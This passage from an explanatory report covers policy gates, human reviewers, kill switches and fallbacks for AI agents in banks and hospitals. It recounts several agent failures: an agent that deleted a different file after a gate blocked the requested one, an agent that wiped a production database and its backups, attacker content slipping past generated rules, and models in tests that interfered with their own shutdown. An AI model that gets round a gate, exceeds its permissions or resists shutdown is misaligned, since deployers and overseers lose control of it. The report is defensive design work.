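Fixed rules add very little delay. NOMOS took about 3 microseconds per decision, and FORGE's median was below one millisecond with 32 agents running at once. The agent's actions after a refusal add more delay. On AgentDojo, FORGE increased the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

Yu and colleagues also built a version in which a language model read the whole conversation before each change. Conversations then took 37.1 seconds on average, compared with 21.3 with the fixed rules, and 250 conversations needed 347 extra model calls. Task success did not differ significantly. When they switched to a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, half the figure for the fixed rules.

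A delay of a few seconds would be tolerable for refunds. The stronger argument for fixed rules is that the slower check gives the bank no measurable benefit in this test, and its quality changes with the model behind it.

### Rules written by language models

Researchers have also tested rules that a language model wrote, and the results are mixed. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a comparison with rules written by people. On a simulated household robot, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote rules for three kinds of agent:

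- For agents that write code, they caught 87% of the risky cases.
- For a self-driving system, they prevented five of eight traffic violations, whereas the hand-written rules prevented all eight.
- For the robot, the paper says in one place that the rules stopped 96% of risky cases, but elsewhere it treats that figure as precision and gives a recall of 71%. If the second description is right, the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

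The mistakes were often crude. A rule about spilling liquids banned all pouring, even watering a plant. A rule for the car made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The model's rules for code tended to protect only the files mentioned in its examples.

Yu and colleagues got better results by restricting the model to a fixed list of conditions and checking its rules automatically. The agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks with these rules, 42.8% with hand-written ones and 46.4% with rules from a larger commercial model. Only the gap between the first two figures was statistically significant, and 50 tasks are too few to show that the methods are equally good. With the automatic checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

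Running the same model on the same policy twice can produce different rules. For AgentDojo's travel tasks, one run produced a rule requiring the user to have named the calendar entry, while the other required only that the user had asked for some change. An attacker's calendar entry got through the weaker rule because the user had asked the agent to send an email. A bank that regenerates its rules whenever its policy changes would have to retest all of them each time, even those for parts of the policy whose wording stayed the same.

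Other designs use a language model while the agent is running. *ShieldAgent* (2025) draws rules from policy documents and uses a model to plan how to check each action. Its benchmark records which policy applies to each case, so testers can see whether a gate flagged an action for the right reason.

*Progent* (2025) has a model write a list of permitted tool calls for each task, based on the user's request. The model can tighten the list as the task proceeds, but loosening it normally requires approval. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the number of completed tasks about the same, even though the researchers approved every loosening automatically.

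Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 and got a less impressive result. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks involved requests to pay a bill without naming the recipient, so the permitted list couldn't restrict which account was paid. Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own product, but this explanation is convincing. It is a reason to base rules on the bank's records rather than infer them from what a customer says.

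### Newer models

The most recent agents in these experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports these results for the airline:

| Agent's model | Tasks completed without FORGE | Tasks completed with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
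| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |

The agents already had the policy in their instructions, so the gains for GPT-5.2 and Claude were in addition to any benefit from reading it. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gain for GPT-5.2 with their own rules, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Two groups using different rules both found gains, which is more persuasive than either result alone. The gain was smaller where the agent was already doing well. For the shop, the average across the three models rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

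A fixed rule's decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action, so the evidence about those decisions should carry over to current models. The gate's effect on completed work is less certain, because better models may propose fewer violations and recover better after a refusal.

Newer models may also find another way to do what the gate blocked. Even the older models sometimes took a wrong action after a refusal. In one run, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the digit 1 appeared in the user's request as a list number.

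Guardrail models generally do worse against deliberate attack than on fixed test sets, so their published accuracy is best read as an upper limit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Benchmarks contain far more violations than ordinary work. Reddy and colleagues saw a gain of 12.4 percentage points across all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they invited violations. This difference also matters for false alarms, because when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

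Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them are violations. A gate catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions:

- There are 100 violations. The gate stops 95 and misses 5.
- There are 99,900 legitimate actions. The gate blocks 999.
- It raises 95 + 999 = 1,094 alarms, and 95 ÷ 1,094, or about 9%, are real.

Catching every violation would barely change this, because 100 real alarms out of 1,099 is still about 9%. Reducing the rate of wrong flags makes a much bigger difference:

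| Legitimate actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

The original gate would look excellent on a benchmark where two-thirds of actions are violations, as with the ungated airline agent, because more than 99% of its alarms would be real. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the gate wrongly flags legitimate actions. A supplier's overall accuracy figure is no substitute, because when only one action in 1,000 is a violation, a gate that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

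If a clerk needs four minutes to check each alarm, checking 1,094 alarms a day takes 73 hours, which is full-time work for nine people. They would find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven cases.

### The people who review held actions

Human review can work well in an experiment. When people reviewed Progent's permissions and every request to loosen them, the attack success rate fell to zero. Only 6% of permission changes needed their approval, so the workload was light. Results have been less encouraging in medical studies of heavier workloads and advice that came, or seemed to come, from a computer.

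Reviewers, even experienced ones, can rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

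Clinicians can dismiss a gate's warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so many of those overrides were probably right. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether clinicians were careless or the alerts were bad.

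Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. A clerk who faces 999 false alarms a day may similarly start to dismiss alarms, having good reason to expect that the next one will be false.

Disagreement with the AI can be a sign of useful review. In Medicare's Texas trial, clinicians overrode the AI in 58% of the cases where it had not approved a request. This suggests that they were doing more than confirming its answer, but it doesn't show that their decisions were correct. To check that, someone would have to review a sample of the cases without seeing what the AI or the first clinician had decided.

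## Building the kill switch

A policy gate lets through any harmful action that its rules don't cover, and the clerks who review held requests will approve some harmful ones. When that happens, the bank has to stop the agent while it is running. This can mean anything from slowing refunds to shutting off the language model, and payments may keep going out even when a manager's screen shows that the stop is complete.

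### Levels of stopping

| Level | What the bank does | When it fits | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Accepts five refunds a minute, down from 20 | The pattern looks odd but may be innocent | Faulty refunds, at a lower rate |
| Disable one tool | Has the gate refuse every refund request | One kind of action is going wrong | The agent's other actions |
| Pause one session | Suspends one customer's conversation | One customer seems to be manipulating the agent | The same trick in other sessions |
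| Revoke one agent's credentials | Cancels its keys and tokens everywhere | An attacker may control the agent | Other copies, and work that other systems have already accepted |
| Stop all agents of a kind | Blocks every copy of the refund agent | The fault lies in shared instructions or software | Agents missing from the bank's register |
| Cut off the model | Blocks all the bank's access to it | The model is unsafe for every use | Tool calls the model has already made |

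The levels can be combined. For a support agent that issues refunds outside the policy, TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting its current sessions.

TechTarget also treats the manual button as a last resort that stops everything. That works poorly for a clerk who only suspects a fault, because the clerk must either do nothing or shut down the whole service. A second button that stops only the refund tool would let the agent keep reading complaints and sorting them for staff.

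When nobody knows how far a fault extends, staff should start with the wider stop and narrow it as they learn more. If one session starts paying false claims, the cause may be a customer who tricked the agent or a mistake in instructions that every copy shares, and pausing that session only stops the customer. A wide stop does more harm in the hospital, where it delays medicines, so the hospital might disable only the tool that sends orders and have the agent pass due renewals to a pharmacist.

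*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Several companies usually control these between them, and a halt at any one place leaves something intact. If the bank shuts down the program's server, for example, someone can start the program again elsewhere. The best place for the bank's main switch is at the connections to tools, because the deployer normally controls them and the gate that holds the payment key is there too.

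The provider can also cut off the model without the bank's agreement. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from everyone because the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The model didn't return worldwide until 1 July, so a deployer needs a fallback even for shutdowns it didn't initiate.

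### Detecting the fault and deciding to stop

A stop has six steps:

1. Detect the fault.
2. Decide to stop.
3. Send the command.
4. Refuse new actions.
5. Deal with actions under way.
6. Confirm that nothing more is taking effect.

Detection often fails because monitoring shows whether the software is running but not whether its work makes sense. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a story about four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until the bill came to $47,000. If the cost built up evenly, it was about $178 an hour, and a $500 daily spending limit would have stopped the loop in under three hours. For the refund agent, the bank should monitor the number of refunds, their total value and the share of complaints the agent accepts.

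Gradual drift is harder to detect because each step looks reasonable. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations and gave an average of nearly four steps' warning. The bank would also need to know the monitor's false-alarm rate before letting it stop anything.

People may then fail to act on what they see. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pilots have training and clear rules, yet only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the required go-around. The bank should therefore set its thresholds in advance. If the rule is to stop whenever refunds exceed $5,000 in a minute, about three times the normal total, the manager on duty doesn't have to weigh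 the embarrassment of a false alarm.

### Sending the command and refusing new actions

Hemingway's simplest switch is a flag that the agent's program reads before each step and cannot change. He suggests keeping it in an environment variable, a shared database or a service that turns software features on and off. The database or the service would work, but an environment variable is a bad choice because a running program keeps the copy it received at the start, so later changes don't reach it. His sample code also leaves the agent running if the flag is missing, although he recommends failing closed. The bank's version should stop the agent if the flag is missing.

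The stop command must also come from someone authorized to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop commands should reach the gate through the bank's login system, never through the agent's conversation.

Even a genuine command may not block new actions. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and offers functions such as "pause for approval" and "cancel". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up one branch of the agent's work while other actions from the same step went ahead. If the refund agent proposed two refunds together and one triggered a pause, the framework could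 pay the other while the manager was still deciding.

Khan then ran four language models on one of these frameworks, LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. When he routed every action through a gate outside the framework, this never happened. The failure is probably rarer in ordinary work, because he had chosen tasks likely to cause it. On a separate customer-service benchmark, the models mostly made their changes one at a time. The external gate added only about a millisecond to each change.

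### Actions already under way

Khan also found that in each of the six frameworks, a cancelled run could complete an action after reporting that it had stopped. The usual cause was a tool running on a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't reach. In three frameworks, an action could take effect after a reported timeout. An external gate can refuse such an action if the request hasn't reached it yet, but it can't recall a refund that the payment system has already accepted.

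Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop are incomplete:

| What the bank sees | What may still act |
|---|---|
| The task confirms its cancellation | Sub-agents, prepared payments and messages already passed on |
| The agent's program has exited | Scheduled jobs, queues and credentials held elsewhere |
| The login system has revoked the token | Tokens derived from it, cached permissions and work already accepted |

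All three signs can appear together while a refund is still waiting in a queue. A worker program on another server then pays it. To prevent this, the bank has to check the agent's permission when the payment enters the queue and again just before it takes effect. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired its permission. Adding a check at the point of effect blocked the action.

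The bank can cancel refunds that it hasn't yet sent. If it has sent a refund and doesn't know the outcome, it should check its status with the payment system and not retry. Completed refunds go on a list for staff to investigate, because stopping the agent doesn't reverse them.

### Confirming that it has stopped

A system can acknowledge a stop order without carrying it out. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a network in which two receivers each passed stop orders to four gateways, which kept cached copies of an agent's permission. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the order, but the order never reached its four gateways, and 112 of 225 calls still took effect.

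The result was the same in every round because the researchers had assigned 112 calls to the four cut-off gateways, so it doesn't show how often such links fail in practice. They also ran an agent that chose its own next call. When the link was blocked, the gateways allowed 344 calls after the stop order, and 145 actions took effect. When the link was working, they refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

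Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues the message and gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver stores it. Then every gateway starts refusing calls, and finally no further effects occur. Only the last two stages show that the agent has stopped. The bank should therefore get a confirmation from every copy of the gate and then check the payment system for refunds dated after the stop.

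Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether an agent has stopped: yes, no and unknown. An "unknown" must not become a "yes" just because time has passed. If one copy of the gate doesn't reply, the manager's screen should show this, and the payment system should reject that copy's key.

### Unregistered agents and sub-agents

The bank can't send a stop command to an agent it doesn't know about. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor NewCore in which most companies could not revoke an agent's access in one step, because agents used borrowed identities or had no owner. If an agent uses a clerk's login, cancelling the login also locks out the clerk. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident.

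Each agent should have its own credentials and a named owner, and the gate should refuse any credentials that aren't on the register. This prevents an unregistered agent from paying a refund, even if nobody finds it. After an incident, the bank also needs to delete the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revocation may end an agent's session but leave its registration and trust relationships in place.

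Some agents hand part of their work to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This is a sensible default, but *VERA* (2026) points out that it may stop a shared agent that still has valid work for someone else, or miss sub-agents in other organisations.

Suppose a translation agent serves both the refund agent and the mortgage department. Under *VERA*'s rule, it would keep running because the mortgage department still authorises it. Zhu and Wang add that its remaining work must move explicitly to the mortgage department's permission, or refund work could continue under the wrong authority. In an emergency, the bank could stop the translation agent too and restart it a few minutes later, since briefly delaying translations does little harm.

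### What each minute costs

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent work at ten times its normal rate. It now pays 200 refunds of $85 a minute, or $17,000 a minute. An alarm sounds after six minutes, the manager takes ten minutes to decide, and the command takes four minutes to reach every system. The table counts every refund in that time as a loss:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
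| All refunds stop after 20 minutes | 20 × $17,000 | $340,000 |
| The same, with a rolling limit of $25,000 per ten minutes | 2 × $25,000 | $50,000 |
| The rolling limit also turns on an automatic pause | 0.52 × $17,000 | about $8,900 |
| No limit, and the bank revokes a 60-minute token at minute 20 | (20 + 60) × $17,000 | up to $1,360,000 |
| No limit, and the bank revokes a 60-second token at minute 20 | (20 + 1) × $17,000 | up to $357,000 |

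Half of the $340,000 goes out while the manager is deciding. The rolling limit helps because it applies throughout the delay without anyone having to act.

The pause takes effect after about 31 seconds. Normal refunds have already brought the rolling total to $17,000, which is $8,000 below the limit. Each minute now adds $17,000 while $1,700 of old refunds drops out, so the total rises by $15,300 a minute and reaches the limit in 8,000 ÷ 15,300 = 0.52 minutes.

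The last two rows depend on how the payment system checks tokens. Many systems accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the agent received a 60-minute token just before the manager revoked it, the payment system would keep accepting refunds for another hour. That extra hour could cost $1,020,000, three times the loss from the original 20 minutes. A 60-second token limits the extra loss to $17,000, provided the issuer doesn't give the agent a new one.

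The payment system could instead check with the issuer before every refund. A revocation would then take effect immediately, but no refund could go out while the issuer was down.

### Permission that expires

Short-lived tokens can also make an agent stop unless something keeps renewing its permission. The agent then stops even if a stop command is lost or the network breaks. Trains have long had a similar dead-man's control, which stops the train if the driver lets go, and *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) lists such controls among the forerunners of the AI kill switch. Perez describes proposals for processors that would run only with periodically renewed authorisation.

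An expiring permission can cause false stops when renewal requests fail. Suppose the permission lasts 60 seconds and one renewal request in 1,000 fails at random. If the agent sends one request a minute, it will stop wrongly about three times every two days. If it sends one every 20 seconds, three requests in a row have to fail, which would happen by chance about once in 600 years.

Real failures aren't independent, however. If the renewal service goes down for five minutes, all three requests will fail and every agent that relies on the service will stop for just over four minutes. This would delay roughly 85 refunds. A 60-minute permission, renewed well before it expired, would outlast the outage but bring back the million-dollar delay. The bank can reasonably choose 60 seconds. A hospital whose agent sends only a few orders a minute might prefer ten minutes, because each false stop delays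 medicines and fewer wrong orders would go out before a real stop took effect.

Perez points out that the method depends on who decides whether to renew the agent's permission, and on what evidence. A script that always renews it protects only against a broken connection. The bank's renewal service should refuse if a manager has stopped the agent, if the refund total is too high or if the decision log has stopped arriving. Letting the permission expire also doesn't stop a queued job that no longer checks it.

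### Who may stop the agent

One person should be able to stop refunds alone. At a loss of $17,000 a minute, waiting five minutes for a second signature costs $85,000, whereas stopping an agent that is working correctly for an hour delays 1,200 refunds. Restarting should require a second person, because a mistake could set off the loss again and the bank has time to get the second approval.

Broader stops can require more authority. Perez reports that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The bank could go further and let any clerk pause the refund tool, while the manager on duty could stop every refund agent. Requiring two people to approve a stop makes sense only where a mistaken stop could do as much harm as a late one, for example when many of a hospital's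 services use the model.

Fear of misuse is a weak reason to restrict access to the kill switch. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. A bank has less reason to fear pranks because its log can record who pressed the button.

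Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system, cases of economic and informational harm mostly had no person with clear authority to do so, while cases involving agents and physical systems mostly lacked the technical means. The database records harms, so it probably misses many incidents that someone stopped early. A refund agent can cause economic harm, so the bank should expect both problems.

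Automatic triggers act faster than any manager and suit narrow stops with a measurable limit, such as the pause on refunds. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that one of its hardware designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. But an outsider may learn to set off an automatic trigger. Someone who can't steal from the bank could still flood it with complaints until refunds stop for everyone. An automatic stop should therefore cover the smallest part of the service that contains the fault, and alert a person who can widen or lift it.

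### Keeping the switch independent of the model

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. Perez, who reviews these experiments, notes that the situations were artificial and that the models often suspected they were being tested. The results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary work. That possibility is reason enough to build a kill switch that works without the model's cooperation.

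Once a payment system has cancelled an agent's key, the agent can't use it to make payments, even if the model refuses to stop. The model could get around this if it had a tool to restore the key, change the stop flag or renew its own permission, so the bank must keep such tools out of its reach. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* studies a different kind of switch, made of text in web pages or tool results that leads an agent to halt. A website's owner might use one against somebody else's agent, but whether it works depends on how the model responds to the text, so cancelling the key is a more reliable way for a bank to stop its own agent.

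Training a model to accept shutdown is still useful alongside a kill switch, because a cooperative model is less likely to try to bypass the switch. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should generally put safety, including not undermining appropriate human oversight, first when aims conflict. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

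### Is the real problem excessive permissions?

Ev Kontsevoy, whose company Teleport sells access controls, argues in TechInformed that anyone who needs a kill switch has already given the agent too much power. He cites PocketOS, where an agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for any manager to react. He adds that many failures come from excessive privileges and involve no malice, and that most companies can't tell which agent did what, so they wouldn't know which one to stop.

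Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, makes a similar case for fixed rules that check every action before it runs. He also sells such a product, and his "kill switch" is actually a policy gate. Yet he says the right measure is how fast a company can stop a rogue agent, which is a reason to have both a policy gate and a kill switch.

Kontsevoy is right about PocketOS. An agent that doesn't need to delete a database and its backups shouldn't be able to, and a faster stop button would have been a poor substitute for removing that permission. He is also right about identity, but the same problem applies equally to his own remedy, because a company that can't identify its agents can't give each one the right permissions.

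The argument is weaker for the refund agent, which has to be able to pay refunds. If it pays them at ten times the normal rate, each $85 payment can still be within its permissions even though the total is wrong. A rolling limit catches this and should be funded first, because it alone reduces the loss from $340,000 to $50,000, while halving the time to stop would reduce it to $170,000. But someone has to think of each limit in advance and set it high enough for normal business. Fraudsters who stay just below the limit could keep stealing until somebody stopped the agent.

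## Keeping the service running after a stop

When a manager stops the refund agent, refunds no longer reach customers at the usual rate of 20 a minute. This does little harm for a few hours. Other AI systems do work that can't wait, and stopping one of them may do more damage than the fault that prompted the stop.

### When stopping does harm

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a consortium of banks, technology companies and academics that discusses AI in finance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members asked in February whether shutting off a system with a kill switch could also impede payments across the financial system. The minutes record the members' views, not the Bank's policy, and mention no case where this has happened.

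How serious the problem is depends on what can't proceed without the AI. Ordinary payments never pass through the refund agent, so stopping it delays only refunds. But a bank might also use AI to check every outgoing payment for fraud. If payments can't leave without that check, stopping the AI also stops wages and rents, and other banks that were expecting the money may run short. If payments leave unchecked, fraudsters can take advantage. The bank needs something in between, such as fixed rules that release small payments to accounts the customer has paid before and hold the rest for staff. The members' objection is a good reason to build that fallback before the switch, but the bank should still have a switch.

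In a hospital, the harm may go unnoticed. For example, nurses might have scored every patient for signs of sepsis on each shift until the hospital installed a sepsis model. If the IT department disabled the model one night because of a fault, the wards would receive no alerts, as on any quiet night, and nobody could tell that the patients were unmonitored. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, 4.1% of the Michigan visits analysed involved sepsis. At that rate, a model set to catch 60% of cases would have caught two or three cases per 100 patients. Doctors would spot some of these anyway, but later. The hospital's switch should therefore alert the nurse in charge of each ward, show "sepsis monitoring off" on the screens and trigger a return to manual scoring.

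### Choosing a safe state for each function

A stop interrupts tasks at different stages, so one safe state rarely suits them all. The system's owner can decide in advance whether to finish, reverse, hold or hand over each task. The choice depends mainly on how long the task can wait and whether leaving it half done is worse than completing or undoing it.

| Unfinished work | Safe state | Reason |
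|---|---|---|
| Refund that the payment system has accepted | Finish | The customer may already have the money |
| Money reserved for a refund the bank hasn't sent | Reverse | Nobody outside the bank has relied on it |
| Complaint the agent was still reading | Hold for a day, then hand over to staff | A short delay costs the customer little |
| Fraud check on an outgoing payment | Hand over to fixed rules at once | Other people depend on the payment |
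| Renewal for a patient with three weeks of medicine left | Hold for a few days | The patient has enough |
| Renewal for a patient with two days left | Hand over to a pharmacist at once | The patient may run out |
| Old prescription cancelled, replacement not yet ordered | Hand over to a pharmacist, who finishes or reverses the change | The patient currently has neither medicine |

A stopped agent must not keep running to finish a task. Once the payment system has accepted a refund, it can complete the refund without the agent. But if the bank stopped the agent because it suspects fraud, it should try to recall even accepted refunds. Every hold needs a deadline, because a renewal that can safely wait at first may become urgent within days.

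### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers have a well-developed method for handing over control, called the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it.
- A simple controller does the job adequately, and engineers have verified it.
- A decision module monitors the system and switches from the complex controller to the simple one when necessary.

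A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module lets the complex controller act only if every state that the action could produce before the next check is recoverable. This is stricter than checking that the system is still safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed, so it still counts as safe, but it isn't recoverable because its brakes can't stop it in time.

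The safety argument depends on the simple controller, the decision module and an accurate model of how the system behaves, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Automated insulin delivery uses a similar handover. A sensor measures the patient's glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. If the sensor signal is lost for long enough, commercial systems generally return to a background insulin rate that the patient and doctor set beforehand. This controls glucose less well, but it doesn't need the sensor or the algorithm.

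The timing of the switch matters because nobody can take back insulin the pump has delivered. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and it shouldn't go below 70. Ignoring food and the background rate, the patient can safely have (110 − 70) ÷ 40 = 1 unit of extra insulin still acting. After two units, glucose would fall towards 30 even if the pump stopped at once. The check has to come before the second unit, like a policy gate, because a kill switch that someone presses when glucose reaches 75 would be too late.

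For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a program that refunds only duplicate charges, which it finds by matching identical payments in the bank's records. People have to take over the rest of the work, because no simple, verified program can read a complaint and nobody has a model of customers' behaviour as good as the models of glucose.

### How many people the fallback needs

A larger example shows how quickly work can pile up. Suppose an AI system clears 8,000 alerts a day about possible money laundering, and the bank has 40 analysts who can each clear 60:

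- The analysts clear 40 × 60 = 2,400 alerts a day.
- The other 8,000 − 2,400 = 5,600 a day pile up.

After five days the backlog is 28,000 alerts. Even if the AI is then switched back on and handles every new alert, the analysts need almost 12 days to clear the old ones. Keeping up without the AI would take 134 analysts, and paying 94 extra analysts to be on standby would probably cost more than the AI saves.

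The bank can close the gap in cheaper ways. In the table, it has agreed fixed rules in advance that can close 3,000 low-risk alerts a day, and it has trained 44 people in other departments to help:

| Fallback | Alerts left for people each day | Alerts they can clear | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 analysts | 8,000 | 2,400 | 5,600 |
| Analysts and fixed rules | 5,000 | 2,400 | 2,600 |
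| Analysts, fixed rules and 44 trained helpers | 5,000 | 5,040 | 0 |

Helpers take time to arrive, so the analysts also need to know which alerts to handle first. They should begin with alerts about money that the bank can still stop. They shouldn't rank alerts by the AI's own risk scores if those scores may be faulty. The amount, the destination and the age of the account are cruder guides, but they don't depend on the AI. A hospital can rank renewals by how many days of medicine the patient has left and how dangerous a missed dose would be, which puts an epilepsy drug well ahead of a skin cream.

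A second AI model can also take over behind the same gate, but the bank has to test it beforehand with its own instructions and tools. According to the Bank of England, consortium members warned that shared dependencies can cause failures across firms even when their models differ. Two models on the same cloud service may fail together, and a popular backup may be overloaded when many firms switch to it at once. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers avoids both problems, though it may perform worse.

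### Whether people keep their skills

The figure of 60 alerts a day may be out of date if the analysts have relied on AI for years. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date of the examination.

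The share of examinations without AI that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Something other than exposure to AI may have caused the fall, because the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance.

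The explanation is less clear because examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

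A Norwegian trial comes closer to the situation after a kill switch, because it took the AI away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
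|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, probably because the three with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's result "a reassuring signal".

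Skill loss is therefore plausible but far from proven, and precautions take fairly little staff time. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. If each of the bank's 40 analysts worked without AI one day in 20, the practice would take up the time of two analysts. The bank would also learn how many alerts its analysts can clear without AI.

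### Stops imposed from outside

The bank can't choose the moment when a provider's service fails or a government orders a model off. It can prepare for each kind of stop:

| Stop | Usual warning | Likely length | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | None | Minutes to hours | Hold work that can wait, and use people or another provider for the rest |
| Provider retires a model | Weeks or months | Permanent | A replacement that the deployer tests before the date |
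| Government order | Possibly none | Unknown | An earlier model, or another provider's |

Government orders to withdraw a model can come abruptly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order that made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Customers also lost access to the sister model Mythos 5, but Anthropic's other models kept working.

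Fable 5 returned 19 days later. If the bank's anti-money-laundering system had depended on it, with only the 40 analysts as a fallback, the backlog would have reached 106,400 alerts (19 days × 5,600 alerts a day). A bank that had already tested an earlier Claude model on the same work could have switched to it on the evening of the stop. An earlier model from the same provider is probably the easiest backup to prepare, though it doesn't help when the provider's whole service is down.

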